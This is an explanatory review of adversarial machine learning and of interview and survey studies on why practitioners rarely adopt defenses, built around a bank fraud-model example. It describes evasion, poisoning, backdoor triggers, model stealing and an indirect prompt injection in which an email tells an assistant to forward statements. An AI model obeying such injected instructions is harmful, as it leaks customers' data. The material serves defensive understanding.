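# Why machine learning practitioners do not adopt adversarial defenses

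## Attacks on machine learning models and the defenses against them

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train it on examples with known answers, then use it on new cases. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that use a model's inputs, outputs or training data to manipulate it or extract information from it, and of defenses against those attacks. The field predates the current AI boom. Researchers were fooling machine-learned spam filters in 2004, and in 2006 they corrupted the training of a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and research on the subject then grew rapidly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US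 National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to mid-2024.

Much of that literature proposes defenses, but few organisations use them. The people who could use them are mostly ML practitioners, who build or run machine learning systems at work (data scientists, data engineers, ML engineers), and the security team, which is responsible for the organisation's information security in general. Whether they are right not to use the defenses depends a good deal on what each attack requires of the attacker and what each defense requires of the people deploying it.

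### The attacks, on one fraud model

Suppose a bank trains a model to spot card fraud. Each training example is a past payment *x* (amount, merchant, time of day, country, the card's recent history) with a label *y*, fraud or genuine. Training sets the model's parameters ω so that its output *f*(*x*, ω) fits *y* as well as possible, in the notation of *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Once in service, the model scores every payment a customer attempts, and the bank approves or declines it. So each attempted payment is a query, and anyone with a card can send one. The bank retrains the model every month on recent payments, with labels that come partly from customers' fraud reports.

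Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For example, a thief with a stolen card wants a fraud detection model to classify his payments as genuine. He can split one large purchase into four, pick a different shop or wait until the afternoon, but he can't change the card's past transactions. If he somehow had the model's parameters (a white-box attack), he could calculate which small change would move the fraud score furthest. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A computer can easily make that many, but the bank would block a stolen card long before the thief had tried that many payments.

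In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the target is a bank's fraud detector, accomplices could open accounts, make purchases in the pattern of the planned fraud and never report them, so that next month's model classifies the pattern as safe. Or they could report hundreds of honest purchases as fraud, until the model declines so many good customers that the bank has to switch it off. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that affects only chosen inputs, such as payments of exactly 41.17 to one particular merchant. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally on all other inputs. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the pattern and to a live input to trigger it.

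The other two attacks on the fraud model extract information from it. In membership inference, the attacker queries the model to learn whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones. The simplest version of the attack therefore computes the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the true label, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. Against the bank, this could confirm that a particular person made a particular payment. The attack works best when the system returns a score, but some versions need only the final decision.

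Model stealing is copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training a new model on the answers. A competitor might want to use the copy itself. A thief who risks having the card blocked after failed attempts can run white-box evasion against his copy in private, as often as he likes, and try only the best result at the bank. This has a decent chance of working because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

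Prompt injection targets language models, such as an assistant that reads emails from a bank's customers and drafts replies. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can place instructions in the material, and the model may follow them instead of its operator's. For example, an attacker could send an email instructing the assistant to forward recent statements to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the user types the instructions, from indirect injection, where a third party plants them in something the model will read and the user is often the victim.

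### How the defenses work

**Adversarial training** addresses evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it and Madry and colleagues developed it into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta,\,\omega),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find, for a training example *x* with correct label *y*, the change δ no larger than ε that makes the loss *L* highest. The outer problem is to choose the parameters ω that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible. At the bank, the training program would disguise each known fraud as convincingly as ε allows and train the model to still classify it as fraud. For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the program approximates it by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the example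 back inside the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside.

Those steps add computation to every pass through the data. The model also usually loses some clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, as it gains robust accuracy, the share on inputs that a specified attack has altered. The protection covers only changes within ε under the chosen measure of distance. A slight change to each pixel is natural to allow for images, but for payments someone has to decide how to measure the distance between categories such as petrol stations and jewellers.

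Adversarial training is an empirical defense, meaning it works against the attacks people have tried on it. Researchers have long been breaking empirical defenses with new attacks tailored to them, so part of the field turned to certified defenses, which mathematically guarantee protection against all attacks up to a stated size.

**Randomized smoothing** is the certified defense that scales best to large models. Instead of asking the model about a payment once, the system asks about many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer. A small malicious change barely alters the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote. With two possible answers, if the winning one gets a share *p* of the vote, the guarantee holds within the radius

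$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64, and no change to the input of smaller length can flip the answer. (In practice the system estimates *p* from a finite sample and uses a cautious lower bound.) When the vote is close to even, the radius shrinks to nothing and that payment gets no useful guarantee. More noise widens the radius but blurs the input, which is where the accuracy goes.

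**Differentially private training** protects the training records. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The ε here is the privacy budget and is unrelated to the ε of adversarial training. When it is small, the bank would have got nearly the same model with or without any one payment, so no amount of querying can reveal much about whether that payment was in the training data. The usual algorithm limits how much each record can change the parameters in a training step and adds random noise to the combined update. Differential privacy limits membership inference by definition, but it gives no guarantee against model stealing because it protects the data, not the model.

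The value of ε matters more than the claim to use differential privacy, because two organisations can both make that claim truthfully and offer very different guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues note that practitioners often choose large values of ε to keep their results usable, and that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61. At that value *e*<sup>ε</sup> is over 300 million, so the formal guarantee alone is very weak, whatever protection the noise gives in practice.

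Checks on data and inputs are a more varied group of defenses. A team can defend against poisoning by cleaning the training set before using it. One early method adds candidate examples one at a time and discards any that make the model less accurate. Others look for outliers, or for clusters of examples that the model represents in an unusual way. These methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data than when the poisoned examples are few and subtle.

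Detecting adversarial examples on a live system is about as hard as classifying them correctly. A more modest defense is to monitor the pattern of queries. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui et al., 2020), which draws on a full-access examination of deployed systems at Microsoft, recommends that a system stop answering after several suspect inputs, since attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt. Limiting queries and returning only a decision instead of a score also slow down model stealing and membership inference. A patient attacker with many accounts can get around all of these defenses.

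A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. The bank might use a second model to check each email for embedded instructions, and a third to check each draft reply for account details. But the checking models can also be attacked, and they can fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing the system on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. For instance, an assistant that reads outside email should not be able to send email.

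### Where each defense goes, and who can put it there

| Defense | Attack it addresses | Stage | Who has to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Training | Whoever trains the model |
| Randomized smoothing | Evasion | Answering queries, and usually training too, so that the model copes with noise | Whoever runs the model, with whoever trains it |
| Differentially private training | Membership inference | Training | Whoever trains the model |
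| Cleaning and checking training data | Poisoning, backdoors | Before training | Data engineers, or the data's supplier |
| Query limits and monitoring | Model stealing, membership inference, black-box evasion | In service | The team that runs the service, often with the security team |
| Guardrails | Prompt injection | In service, around the model | The application's developer or the model's supplier |

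The last column depends on where the model came from. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, guidance from an open community of security specialists, describes three arrangements. An organisation that uses a hosted model controls its own application, prompts, permissions and monitoring, while the supplier runs the model. An organisation that downloads a model and runs it is also responsible for choosing the model, checking that nobody has tampered with it and securing the machines it runs on. Only an organisation that trains or adapts a model controls the training data and process. If the bank rents its fraud model, its data scientists can't apply adversarial training, but they can ask whether the vendor did.

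Even a team that trains its own model has a reason to prefer defenses outside it. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depends on a model's outputs having a familiar distribution, which makes the model slow to replace. They preferred to leave the model unchanged and protect it with separate algorithms, which engineers can patch quickly when a new attack appears. But an attack that gets past these algorithms can fool the model as easily as before.

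### What counts as an adversarial defense

An adversarial defense is a technique aimed specifically at the attacks above. General security measures, such as passwords, access control and software updates, protect a fraud model the same way they protect a payroll database. They also help against adversarial attacks, since an attacker needs access to the training data to edit it. Procedures such as documentation, risk registers and incident plans help people notice an attack and respond to it, but they don't make the model harder to fool.

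Studies classify defenses differently. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts 37 controls into organisational, technical and machine-learning-specific groups. The organisational controls include access rights, documentation and incident response. Adding adversarial examples to the training set is specific to machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues treat removing suspicious samples from the training data as a standard mitigation for poisoning, but ENISA lists it as a technical control, among those it calls more classic.

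Adoption figures are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of measure respondents were asked about. For example, a bank that restricts access, documents its models, has an incident plan and cleans its training data could report four security measures for its machine learning. Only the data cleaning is an adversarial defense on a strict definition, and under ENISA's grouping, none of the four is a control specific to machine learning.

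### From knowing of a defense to using it

Adopting a defense means using it in a deployed system. A team that has only read about adversarial training, or tried it on a test copy of a fraud-detection model, has not adopted it. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) divides the stages before adoption into exposure to the subject, risk assessment, and implementation. Implementation is worth splitting further, because a team may lack either permission to act or a suitable defense, and these problems have different remedies.

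A practitioner has to know that the attack exists and that it works through the model's ordinary inputs or training data, without breaking into a server. The practitioner then has to judge the risk, which requires a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Evtimov and colleagues add a comparison that security engineers routinely make, between what an attack would cost the attacker and what it would bring in. In the bank's case, thieves profit directly from evasion, but it is hard to name anyone who would profit from learning that a certain grocery bill was in the training set. The bank could reasonably defend against evasion and leave membership inference alone. Someone who only counted the defenses in use could not tell whether the bank had made that decision or had never heard of membership inference.

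Someone must then have permission to accept a less accurate model, as well as computing time and staff. Different people often control these. The data scientist controls training and the security team controls query limits, but neither has a say over the other's part.

Finally, practitioners need a defense that suits their model and data. Vassilev and colleagues observe that most mitigations for backdoors target image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger pattern. Such mitigations are little help to people who work with payment records. These steps do not always happen in order. A bank that rents a language model may also get the supplier's guardrails, and so be using a defense against an attack that none of its staff have heard of.

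## Interviews: the reasons practitioners give

Three research teams published interviews with machine learning practitioners between 2020 and 2023.

### Twenty-eight organisations, mostly large

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation, the interviewers, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's infrastructure. At some of the smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

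All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that didn't properly answer as lacking tools. A table in the paper reports the same 22-to-3 split for a different question, whether the organisation secures its machine learning systems today. An organisation can lack good tools and still do something to secure its systems, so the figure of 22 is only a rough guide to adoption.

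One security analyst explained that adversarial machine learning was a low priority because the organisation's main problems were malware and spearphishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their target). Compared with those, the analyst said, it "looks futuristic". These priorities may well be right for an organisation that deals with phishing every week.

Other answers were mistaken. Many security analysts believed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, the free software libraries that most of these organisations used to build models, were already secure against adversarial attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were used to ordinary software, where they assume that a library from Google or Facebook has been through security testing. But even a library with no bugs will train a model that an attacker can fool, because it runs whatever training procedure the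 developer chooses, and the developer has to add adversarial training to that procedure.

Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a service. A respondent from one of them expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. That expectation is more reasonable, since the provider controls the training, but it only protects the customer if the provider has agreed to supply them.

The sample leaves out startups, as the paper acknowledges, and 22 of the 28 organisations are in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. Most were in the United States or Europe, and all had fairly mature machine learning programmes. Such organisations are likely to be better prepared than most, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate how many lacked tools. Their comments about vendors deserve more caution, because the interviewers worked for Microsoft, which sells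 one of the rented services in question.

### Small firms in Europe

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant drew the steps of a machine learning project they had worked on and then discussed where someone might attack it.

Four of the 15 participants passed responsibility for adversarial attacks to somebody else. One at a human resources company called them a concern for other teams, and one in healthcare thought the client was more likely to be the weak point. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks. A participant who worked on medical models couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling one. Bieringer and colleagues found no such tendency with ordinary security threats, such as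 stolen passwords, which participants accepted without question.

A threat model starts with asking what an attacker would gain, so the participants' doubts are not necessarily denial. These participants may have stopped their analysis too early, or they may have been right about their own systems. The interviewers didn't investigate each system closely enough to tell which.

Eight participants in the study mentioned some measure that makes an adversarial attack harder, but often they had it for another reason. One company sent uncertain cases back into the training data to improve its model. Others had people check the model's output. Three used explainable models, which let a person see what drove a decision, but only one of the three did so with attackers in mind. These cases make it harder to separate adopters from non-adopters. Nine participants also believed that techniques they already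 used worked as defenses, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

Bieringer and colleagues also point to a mismatch between research and demand. Academics have worked mostly on evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples. When Kumar and colleagues asked the organisations in their study which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples.

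### Twenty-one practitioners from Upwork

Unlike those two studies, Mink and colleagues' was designed to explain why defenses go unused, and it gives the most detailed account of the reasons. They recruited through Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, and advertised the interview as a 90-minute job paying $89. Applicants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models, or preparing data for them, at a company. The advertisement didn't mention security or privacy, so that people who already cared about those subjects would be no more likely to apply.

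The interviewers waited to raise the subject during the conversation too. They asked first how participants learned new things, then about their current project and team, then about security in general, and only then whether they knew of adversarial machine learning. They then gave every participant a definition and examples, so that everyone could discuss the same thing. This order lets researchers see whether anyone raises attacks on models unprompted.

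The researchers invited 23 people and dropped two who lacked the experience they had claimed. One of the remaining 21 was an acquaintance with whom the researchers had tried out the questions. The participants lived in 14 countries and worked on sales forecasts, property valuations, speech recognition and product recommendations, among other things. Their average age was 27, and they had between one and 14 years of experience.

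Nearly half of them did not know of adversarial machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defense against it.

### Learning about the attacks

Several participants thought that security had nothing to do with their work, an attitude that gives the paper its title. Participant 13 (P13), a data engineer, considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields" and did not want to learn more. P05, who forecasts finances and detects faulty car parts, worried about data leaks but not about anything specific to models. P02, who builds a system that summarises clients' contracts, had heard of security problems with data but never with models.

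P05 and P02 took care with security, but they had learned to protect a dataset by controlling who can open the file. Membership inference gets around that protection because it needs only the model's outputs. Someone who has never heard of the attack has no reason to suspect that a trained model can leak data.

Participants were unlikely to hear of adversarial machine learning at work. They said the field produces far more than anyone can read, so they learned what a project, an employer or a degree required. Clients and managers set the project requirements, and participants doubted that either group knew or cared about adversarial attacks. Company security training covered passwords, access to code and data, and phishing. P15, who worked for a data science contractor, had taken extra certificates to show big clients that the company took privacy seriously. Client demand can therefore get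 people to study, but the researchers knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning for clients to request.

Three participants had studied the subject in a university course, all during a master's degree. Each could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a defense in concrete terms. Two of the courses had consisted largely of reading research papers. No participant had come across the subject in an online course, although many, especially those without a technical degree, relied on such courses to learn the rest of machine learning.

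Research papers were the main source of detailed information, and participants found them hard to use. P20 had no time to read enough of them. P02 had to read a paper three or four times because it did not explain the basics. P03, a data scientist in sales forecasting, complained that papers rarely show whether a technique is feasible in practice. P16, who works on automated transcription, said that reproducing a paper's results was never straightforward. P07, who did read papers, guessed that one in ten practitioners could read them.

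Podcasts, blogs and social media reached more people but mainly covered attacks. P03 had heard on a podcast about people fooling image detectors and would not otherwise have known of the subject. For other topics, participants started with a blog post and then dug deeper, but none reported doing so for this subject.

Colleagues usually fill gaps in a practitioner's knowledge by recommending and explaining papers, but only P07 had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. P13's company held lunchtime talks to introduce staff to ideas from outside their own project, but when asked, P13 said none had been about security.

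Ignorance is clearly a large part of why this group doesn't adopt defenses. Most of that ignorance exists because practitioners learn what their work requires, which had never included this subject. After hearing the definition, some of them, including P14, wanted to look for a course. The researchers didn't check whether anyone took one.

### Judging the risk

Nearly all the participants tested their models before release, but only one had ever tested a model against adversarial attacks. The others used the standard measures of performance. In a fraud detector, for example, these would include precision, the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent, and recall, the share of frauds that the model flags. The F1 score combines the two:

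$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Teams calculate metrics such as F1 on ordinary data. A high F1 score shows that the model handles payments like those in the test set, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles payments that a thief has designed to get past it. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

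Some teams did try to break their models by hand. P05 would invite four colleagues to feed a new model any input they liked, telling them, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but the testers were looking for the kinds of strange input a person would think of. They were unlikely to find the small, calculated change that an evasion attack would use.

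None of the 21 participants monitored a deployed model for adversarial attacks. P15's team compared its current data with data from a month earlier to check for drift. P10, who works on speech recognition, waited for clients to report errors. Methods like these could catch a poisoning attack that visibly damages the model, but only after the damage. A handful of altered inputs would not noticeably change the monthly statistics. Several participants did no monitoring. Reports from practitioners like these that they have never seen an attack are therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

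The participants who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood what an attacker needs. P15's company let clients query its models over the internet, and a black-box attack needs only that kind of query. P15 knew about adversarial examples but thought they were possible only if someone got deep enough into the company's internal systems to modify the data.

Bieringer and colleagues heard the same mistake from their participants. One thought that evasion would require knowing which keys the company used. Another thought that membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers, and a third thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. The two studies recruited in different ways and from mostly different countries, so the mistake seems common. It is also understandable, since most computer attacks begin with unauthorized access.

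P08, a data scientist and manager at a bank, made a related mistake about defenses. The bank's models used sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores, and clients could submit inputs and see the results. P08 wasn't worried, because the security team would be the first line of defense. But keeping intruders out doesn't stop a client who is allowed to query the models from using the answers to extract information about other people. Mink and colleagues conclude that such a client could extract data unless the bank used techniques specific to machine learning. That is slightly too strong, because the bank could also limit how often each client queries the models, though P08 didn't say that it did.

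These two cases are the study's best evidence that people decide against defenses for bad reasons, but they don't show that the decisions were wrong. Mink and colleagues call P15's system vulnerable, and an attack on it was possible. How likely an attack was depends on what someone could gain from a wrong answer, and P15 did not disclose what the models were for. If the models estimated demand for office furniture, for example, P15's decision was defensible even though the reasoning was faulty.

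### Putting a defense in place

Practitioners who know of an attack and take it seriously still need other people's cooperation, and many of these participants hardly knew who those people were. Data engineers collected and cleaned data without knowing what the models would need, and data scientists trained models on data whose origins they couldn't describe. P02's team received its data from the client, did little work on it and started training. Several participants considered data from inside the company safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

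Dividing work between teams matters most for backdoors, which span data collection, training and service. If a different team handles each step and the teams don't talk to each other, nobody can see the whole attack. The security team was often even more removed. P08 was counting on the bank's security team to stop attacks, but had never worked on a project with them and described the two as living in "two different sets of worlds".

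When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants often named someone else or nobody. P02 said there was no such person. P09, who had worked at several companies, said that "nobody cares about this". Only one participant's organisation had a team for this work.

| Who was asked | Whom they named | Study |
|---|---|---|
| P17, logistics prediction | The security programmer | Mink and colleagues |
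| P01, property valuation | The web developers, if an attack caused a bug | Mink and colleagues |
| P11, macroeconomic forecasting | Security or IT staff | Mink and colleagues |
| P20, classifying survey participants | The owner of the company, in the event of a breach | Mink and colleagues |
| A practitioner in human resources | Other teams | Bieringer and colleagues |
| Security analysts at several organisations | The makers of machine learning libraries | Kumar and colleagues |
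| A customer of a rented service | The service's provider | Kumar and colleagues |

The practitioners mostly hold the security staff responsible, and the security staff in the earlier study held the software vendors responsible. Kumar and colleagues also found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems. Even a capable security team would set query limits only if it knew the model needed them.

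Some participants acted without being told to. P20 removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right, and P06 spoke of a code of honour. Others, such as P14, did only what the company's rules required. In a company with no rule about attacks on models, protection therefore depends on which kind of person is doing the job. Even P20 was addressing ordinary privacy, a kind of risk that participants already understood.

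Practitioners repeatedly cited deadlines. P17 described project schedules so short that they left no time or energy for security. P20 pointed out that a team would need time to understand the defenses before it could install one. Cost was another reason. P07 estimated that a proper defense requires three or four very expensive specialists and costs millions of dollars a year in total. That figure comes from the defense sector, where attackers are unusually capable, and an online shop could do something useful for far less. But a company that believes it must spend millions to protect its models at all will usually go without a defense.

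Participants disagreed about giving up accuracy. P17 thought customers would accept a less accurate model if the alternative was the collapse of the project. P11 said that a bank wouldn't, because less accurate predictions lose it money, and concluded that "the security guys need to adopt, not the modelers". The cost argument is reasonable, since a bank that would lose more money from a less accurate model than from attacks should keep the more accurate one, but P11 gave no estimate of either loss. The conclusion doesn't follow, because some defenses have to be built into training, whoever pays for them. Only one participant had ever implemented a defense, so most of what participants said about accuracy was expectation, and the actual loss would have to be measured.

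Finally, many participants said they would look for something ready-made. P01 would search for a Python package, and P13 would see what Google Cloud offered. None of the 21 knew of any tool for the purpose, although several free ones existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and SecML. Some of the apparent shortage of tools is therefore a lack of awareness, but the existing tools were also limited. Kumar and colleagues wrote that these three offered a certain degree of testing against attacks but did not yet cover model stealing or membership inference. Such testing is useful for finding weaknesses, but P01 was hoping for a package that would remove them.

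### The participant who did face attackers

P07 was an exception to nearly all of the above. P07 was a data scientist with six years' experience who worked with classified military data for a defense intelligence agency and reported seeing adversarial attacks "all the time". Only P07 recalled being assigned a task that explicitly included protection against them. Mink and colleagues don't identify the one participant who had implemented a defense, but it was presumably P07.

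P07 said the subject sounds like a "boogeyman" to many engineers. P07 thought commercial companies have other concerns, and gave the example of Facebook, which cares more about keeping people on its platform. This is close to the argument that non-adoption is rational because organisations with attackers defend themselves and the others spend their money elsewhere.

P07's own account complicates that argument, because even in this field clients often did not ask for protection. P07's team had to insist on it and persuade private data suppliers that the attacks were more than something they had once read about in a paper. The team could do this because it already had the expertise. Without specialists, the project might have had no defenses, even though it would have faced the same enemies.

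P13, the data engineer who saw computer science and cybersecurity as separate fields, had worked on radar for a defense contractor. Working in defense was evidently not enough to make someone think about attacks on models. P07 had four more years' experience than P13, as well as expert colleagues, a habit of reading papers and daily contact with attacks. Two people are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

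### How the barriers feed each other

Mink and colleagues present exposure, assessment and implementation as successive stages, but their interviews suggest something more like a circle. P15 appears at almost every point on it. P15's clients wanted evidence that the company took privacy seriously, so P15 took courses in that. The courses didn't cover attacks on models, and P15 went on believing that adversarial examples required access to the backend. On that belief there was no reason to watch the queries coming in from clients, and the monthly comparison of data would not have revealed an evasion attack. If one had happened, P15 would probably have had nothing to report to the clients, who would have had no new reason to ask for anything more than privacy certificates. (The slides from Mink and colleagues' conference talk credit the remark about the backend to P03. The paper attributes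 it to P15 and describes P15's company in some detail, so it is probably the better guide.)

The organisational barriers make this worse. When nobody is responsible for protecting the model from attacks, nobody has a reason to learn about them. Someone who hasn't learned about them can't explain to a manager why the project needs another two weeks, and will lose the argument to a colleague who wants the time for a new feature. The feature's benefit is visible, while the defense visibly takes time and only prevents attacks that the team couldn't have detected anyway.

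A single demand, such as a client's insistence on a test against evasion, might lead to several changes at once, because the team would have to learn about evasion, assign the job and find the time. But fixing one barrier might also achieve nothing. Even if P02 took an excellent course on poisoning, P02 would still receive data from a client without knowing what the data engineers had done to it, and would have nobody to report a suspicion to.

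### How far the interviews can be trusted

Mink and colleagues deliberately report most of their findings with words like "several" and "a few" because they were trying to discover which barriers exist. They stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new themes, which gives some confidence that their list is fairly complete for people like those they interviewed, but it doesn't show which barriers are common.

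The other studies report counts, but their samples are too small to generalise from. Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants (27%) passed responsibility to others. Even if those 15 had been a random sample of all practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 55%. But the researchers found them through start-up databases and personal contacts, and some participants recommended their own colleagues.

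Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never tried to install a defense. Nearly half learned what adversarial machine learning was during the interview, and then had to say what would stop them from defending against it. Their answers about deadlines and accuracy are guesses, though informed ones, because they know their workplaces well. Someone who blames a lack of time might spend a free month building a better model instead. To test whether a barrier matters, a researcher would have to remove it for some teams and leave it in place for others. The paper's recommendations, such as putting a security advocate on each machine learning team, are therefore untested for these defenses.

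The word "barrier" also biases the results slightly, because it implies that practitioners would and should adopt defenses if nothing stood in the way. If a company had carefully calculated that a defense would cost it more than the attacks, a study of barriers would still record its data scientist as reporting a conflict with business priorities, in the same category as someone who had never thought about it.

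The 21 interviewees came from a freelancing site, but only three described themselves as self-employed. Twelve had full-time jobs, and the rest were students, part-time workers or looking for work. Their lack of seniority is a bigger limit on whom they represent. People in their twenties who take an $89 interview are unlikely to set security policy at a large bank, and they may not know what their employer's security team does. P02, for example, said that nobody is responsible for security, but may not have been told who is.

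Interviews inside large companies would help, but they are hard to get. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both refused after an internal risk assessment. Kumar and colleagues reached large organisations and found a shortage of tools there, which makes it unlikely that the problem is confined to small firms and junior staff. But they published only a few short remarks from each side, far too few to trace the reasons as Mink and colleagues do.

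A more recent study, *The Perils of Agency* (2026), did gain access to a large company. It draws on interviews with 35 developers at IBM who build agentic AI products, in which a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Its three research questions concern developers' awareness of risks, motivation to address them and ability to do so, which is close to the scheme Mink and colleagues used. However, it covers product risks in general, and it recruited only developers who already had experience of addressing them. IBM also had an internal AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time. The interviews can therefore show what hinders developers who try to address risks, but not how many others at IBM, or at a large company without an ethics board, have never tried.

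## Questionnaires: how common the barriers are

Finding out how common the barriers are requires asking many more people the same questions. Three questionnaires run between 2020 and 2023 reached 83, 139 and 271 people, and a fourth, with 12 respondents, appeared in 2026. None used a random sample, so how each team found its respondents matters a lot.

### Who answered

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020. The researchers advertised it through their institutes' websites and social media and in machine learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and they paid nothing. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished, and the researchers removed the 11 students, leaving 83. Most of the 83 worked in Europe, 59% had only one to three years' experience with machine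 learning, and 48 did at least some of their work in academic research. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) wrongly gives the number of participants as 72.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people, who were also unpaid. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Much the same team later surveyed 271 people, mainly about who could access their data and models (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

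The biggest problem with the first two samples is self-selection, which can exclude the people a study of non-adoption needs to hear from. Boenisch and colleagues introduced their questionnaire as being about security and privacy, so people uninterested in those subjects could leave before answering. Nine people told Grosse and colleagues that they had decided not to take part after looking at the questionnaire, because they knew too little, had never come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field.

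The answers also suggest that the respondents were unusual. About 29% of the 139 had taken a lecture or an intensive course in adversarial machine learning. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 freelancers without advertising the subject, and only three had studied it at university. The questionnaires therefore probably overstate how much practitioners know. They may also overstate how often attacks happen, because people who have seen one have more reason to respond.

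### Knowing the attacks and using the defenses

Boenisch and colleagues asked about four attacks: poisoning, evasion, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and impersonation (making an input that the model mistakes for someone else's). They explained each in a sentence or so, in case people knew it by another name. More than half of the respondents had heard of each attack, but 24% had heard of none. Nearly half of the interviewees had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Self-selection could account for the gap. The explanations could too, because recognising a description is easier than defining a term.

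The questionnaire also listed 14 protections, which Boenisch and colleagues had collected from the free-text answers to a pilot study. The researchers then grouped them by how many respondents knew and used them:

| Protections | Familiarity | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Data sanitization, access control, system security, ensemble learning (combining several models), recording where data came from, watching the model's inputs | Widest | Up to half had implemented them |
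| Adversarial training, smoothing the model's outputs, delaying its answers, federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners) | Lower, but higher than for the next group | Few had implemented them |
| Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data), watermarking models, matching records between databases without revealing them | Most respondents did not know them | Very few had implemented them |

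Most of the adoption is in the first group, which consists mainly of general security measures and ordinary machine learning practice. Data sanitization and monitoring inputs can defend against poisoning and evasion, but people also do both to catch ordinary errors. The second group contains the methods that Boenisch and colleagues describe as specific to securing models, including adversarial training.

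One figure in the paper comes close to an adoption rate for adversarial defenses, but its meaning is unclear. For each attack, between 10% and 20% of respondents chose the answer "implemented". In the paper's discussion of the result, this means they had carried out the attack, for instance to test a defense. But according to the questionnaire description and the chart caption, the question was about measures against the attack. The second reading is more likely because it matches what respondents saw. Even then, "implemented" could include a trial on a research project, which would not count as adoption.

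Boenisch and colleagues also asked about eight software libraries for protecting models, including CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Very few respondents had used any of them. Only TensorFlow Privacy, a library for differentially private training, was known to about half. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees knew of any such tool.

The paper's main conclusion is that awareness was "relatively low", and it supports this partly with an awareness score. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a single hidden quantity that would explain why people who know one item on a list tend to know the others. They then rescaled each person's factor score *F* to run from 0 to 1:

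$$a=\frac{F-F_{\min}}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}}$$

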